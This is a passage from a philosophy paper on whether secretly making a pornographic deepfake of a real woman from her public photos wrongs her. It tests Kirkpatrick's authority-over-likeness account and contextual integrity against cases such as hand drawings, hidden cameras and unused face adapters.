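The second and fourth verdicts are awkward. Öhman discusses a man who draws highly realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day, and calls him perhaps only "creepy". But if a drawing could pass for a photograph, it is hard to believe that making it with a pencil keeps it from being a wrong. Kirkpatrick can reply that a drawing, however skilful, is not presented as the woman's own performance, but the secret video is not presented to anyone that way either. And if simulating someone without permission is always a wrong,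 the juggling video is one too, though surely a tiny one.

### Whether any information flows

Kirkpatrick doubts that privacy can explain the wrong. He considers the four privacy violations in a standard American classification: intrusion, publicising embarrassing facts, publicity that gives a false impression, and using someone's likeness for one's own advantage. A secret video made from public pictures does not fit the first three. He doubts that it fits the fourth, because many people make deepfakes to intimidate or amuse. That reason is weak here, since the man made the video for his own pleasure. Kirkpatrick does not discuss contextual integrity, which can be violated without an intrusion or a true and embarrassing fact.

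Contextual integrity requires a flow of information, however, and it is difficult to find one here. The teacher's holiday pictures reached the man when she posted them, and he was entitled to look. Nobody has sent anything to anyone since. The software is a tool he runs himself, not a separate sender. He has not learned anything about her, because he knows the scene is invented. In the Grok case, a company's account posted the image where the pictured woman's followers could see it. Here there is no new recipient, so on a strict reading the theory has nothing to evaluate.

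A defender of contextual integrity can point to the flow that did occur, when the teacher posted her pictures for people to look at. If that purpose was a condition on the flow, the man broke it, just as a researcher can break a limit on what a patient's record may be used for without passing the record to anyone.

That condition is too broad. People don't post holiday pictures so that strangers can take them to a hairdresser or practise drawing from them, but strangers who do these things break no rule. The condition has to be narrower, letting viewers do much as they like with the pictures except make sexual images from them. Most people who post photographs probably expect this, as the opposition to creating deepfakes in the survey by Brigham and others suggests. The teacher could also waive the condition, so it protects a claim of hers. With this addition, contextual integrity implies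 that the man breached a norm owed to her.

The evaluation seems harder because none of the teacher's own interests has suffered, but it covers the whole practice of making such videos. People can know that others make them without ever knowing whose faces are in them. Perfect secrecy might make this worse, because nobody could check whether their own face had been used. Some people, mostly women, would stop posting pictures, while the men who make the videos would lose little if they had to watch willing performers instead. The evaluation therefore supports the norm. Like Öhman's argument, this one is about the practice, but it also includes a norm that connects the practice to a claim the teacher has.

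However, the wrong does not seem to depend on the terms of her post. Suppose the teacher has never put a picture online, and the man films her from his window as she walks to work. A pornographic video made from that film seems no better than one made from her holiday pictures, though she sent him nothing and had no chance to set a condition. A defender can correctly reply that walking down a street also passes on information, under a norm that lets others look but not make pornography from what they see. But the same rule then decides both cases, that nobody may make sexual images of a person who has not agreed. Contextual integrity can accommodate this rule but does not explain it, because the rule is about what people may make and would be just as plausible if no information had passed.

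### How serious the wrong is

Even if the man breaks a condition on the teacher's post, this shows at most that he wrongs her, not that the wrong is grave. If he had used her beach pictures to make the private juggling video, he would have departed just as far from the purpose she posted them for, and she would have little to complain about.

Under contextual integrity, the type of information is different, because norms about sexual information are unusually strict. But much of their strictness concerns who gets to know or see something. Suppose the man had hidden a camera in the teacher's bedroom and watched the recording alone. He would have gained real information that she keeps from him, and contextual integrity explains well why that is serious. The deepfake gives him no such information. The theory therefore implies that the secret deepfake is a considerably smaller wrong than the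 secret recording. Some people will accept this, but anyone who thinks the two are almost equally bad must appeal to something besides information.

Kirkpatrick has a similar difficulty, because the juggling video also uses the teacher's face without permission. He calls the harms that deepfakes cause secondary wrongs, but there are none here. He could say that authority over sexual matters is more important than authority over other things. People accept this about their bodies, since touching someone sexually while they sleep is far worse than tapping them on the shoulder. How serious the secret video is then depends on how similar a person's likeness is to their body in this respect. De Ruiter's point that people identify with their faces suggests that the two are closely similar, but a picture can be remade or deleted without anything happening to the person.

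Kirkpatrick also says that the man subordinates the teacher by treating her as a prop for his gratification. This explains the seriousness of the wrong better than authority does, since someone could make a juggling video of her without treating her as a prop. It also brings Kirkpatrick's view close to Rini and Cohen's, so it faces a similar difficulty with fantasies that express the same attitude.

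Someone might train an adapter on the teacher's photographs and never generate an image with it. Kirkpatrick holds that people have authority over whether others use their face as raw material for generating new performances, which seems to make the training itself wrong. But his underlying reason is that nobody else should author her actions, and an unused adapter has produced none. She can still reasonably object to the adapter, as she could if a neighbour copied her front door key and kept the copy in a drawer. The key is useful only for opening her door, just as the adapter is useful only for producing her likeness. A general image model is different because her photographs help it to produce faces, but hardly ever hers. Kirkpatrick's argument therefore supports a complaint about training from the women depicted on Civitai, but gives little support to one from people in LAION-5B whose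 faces no user can reproduce.
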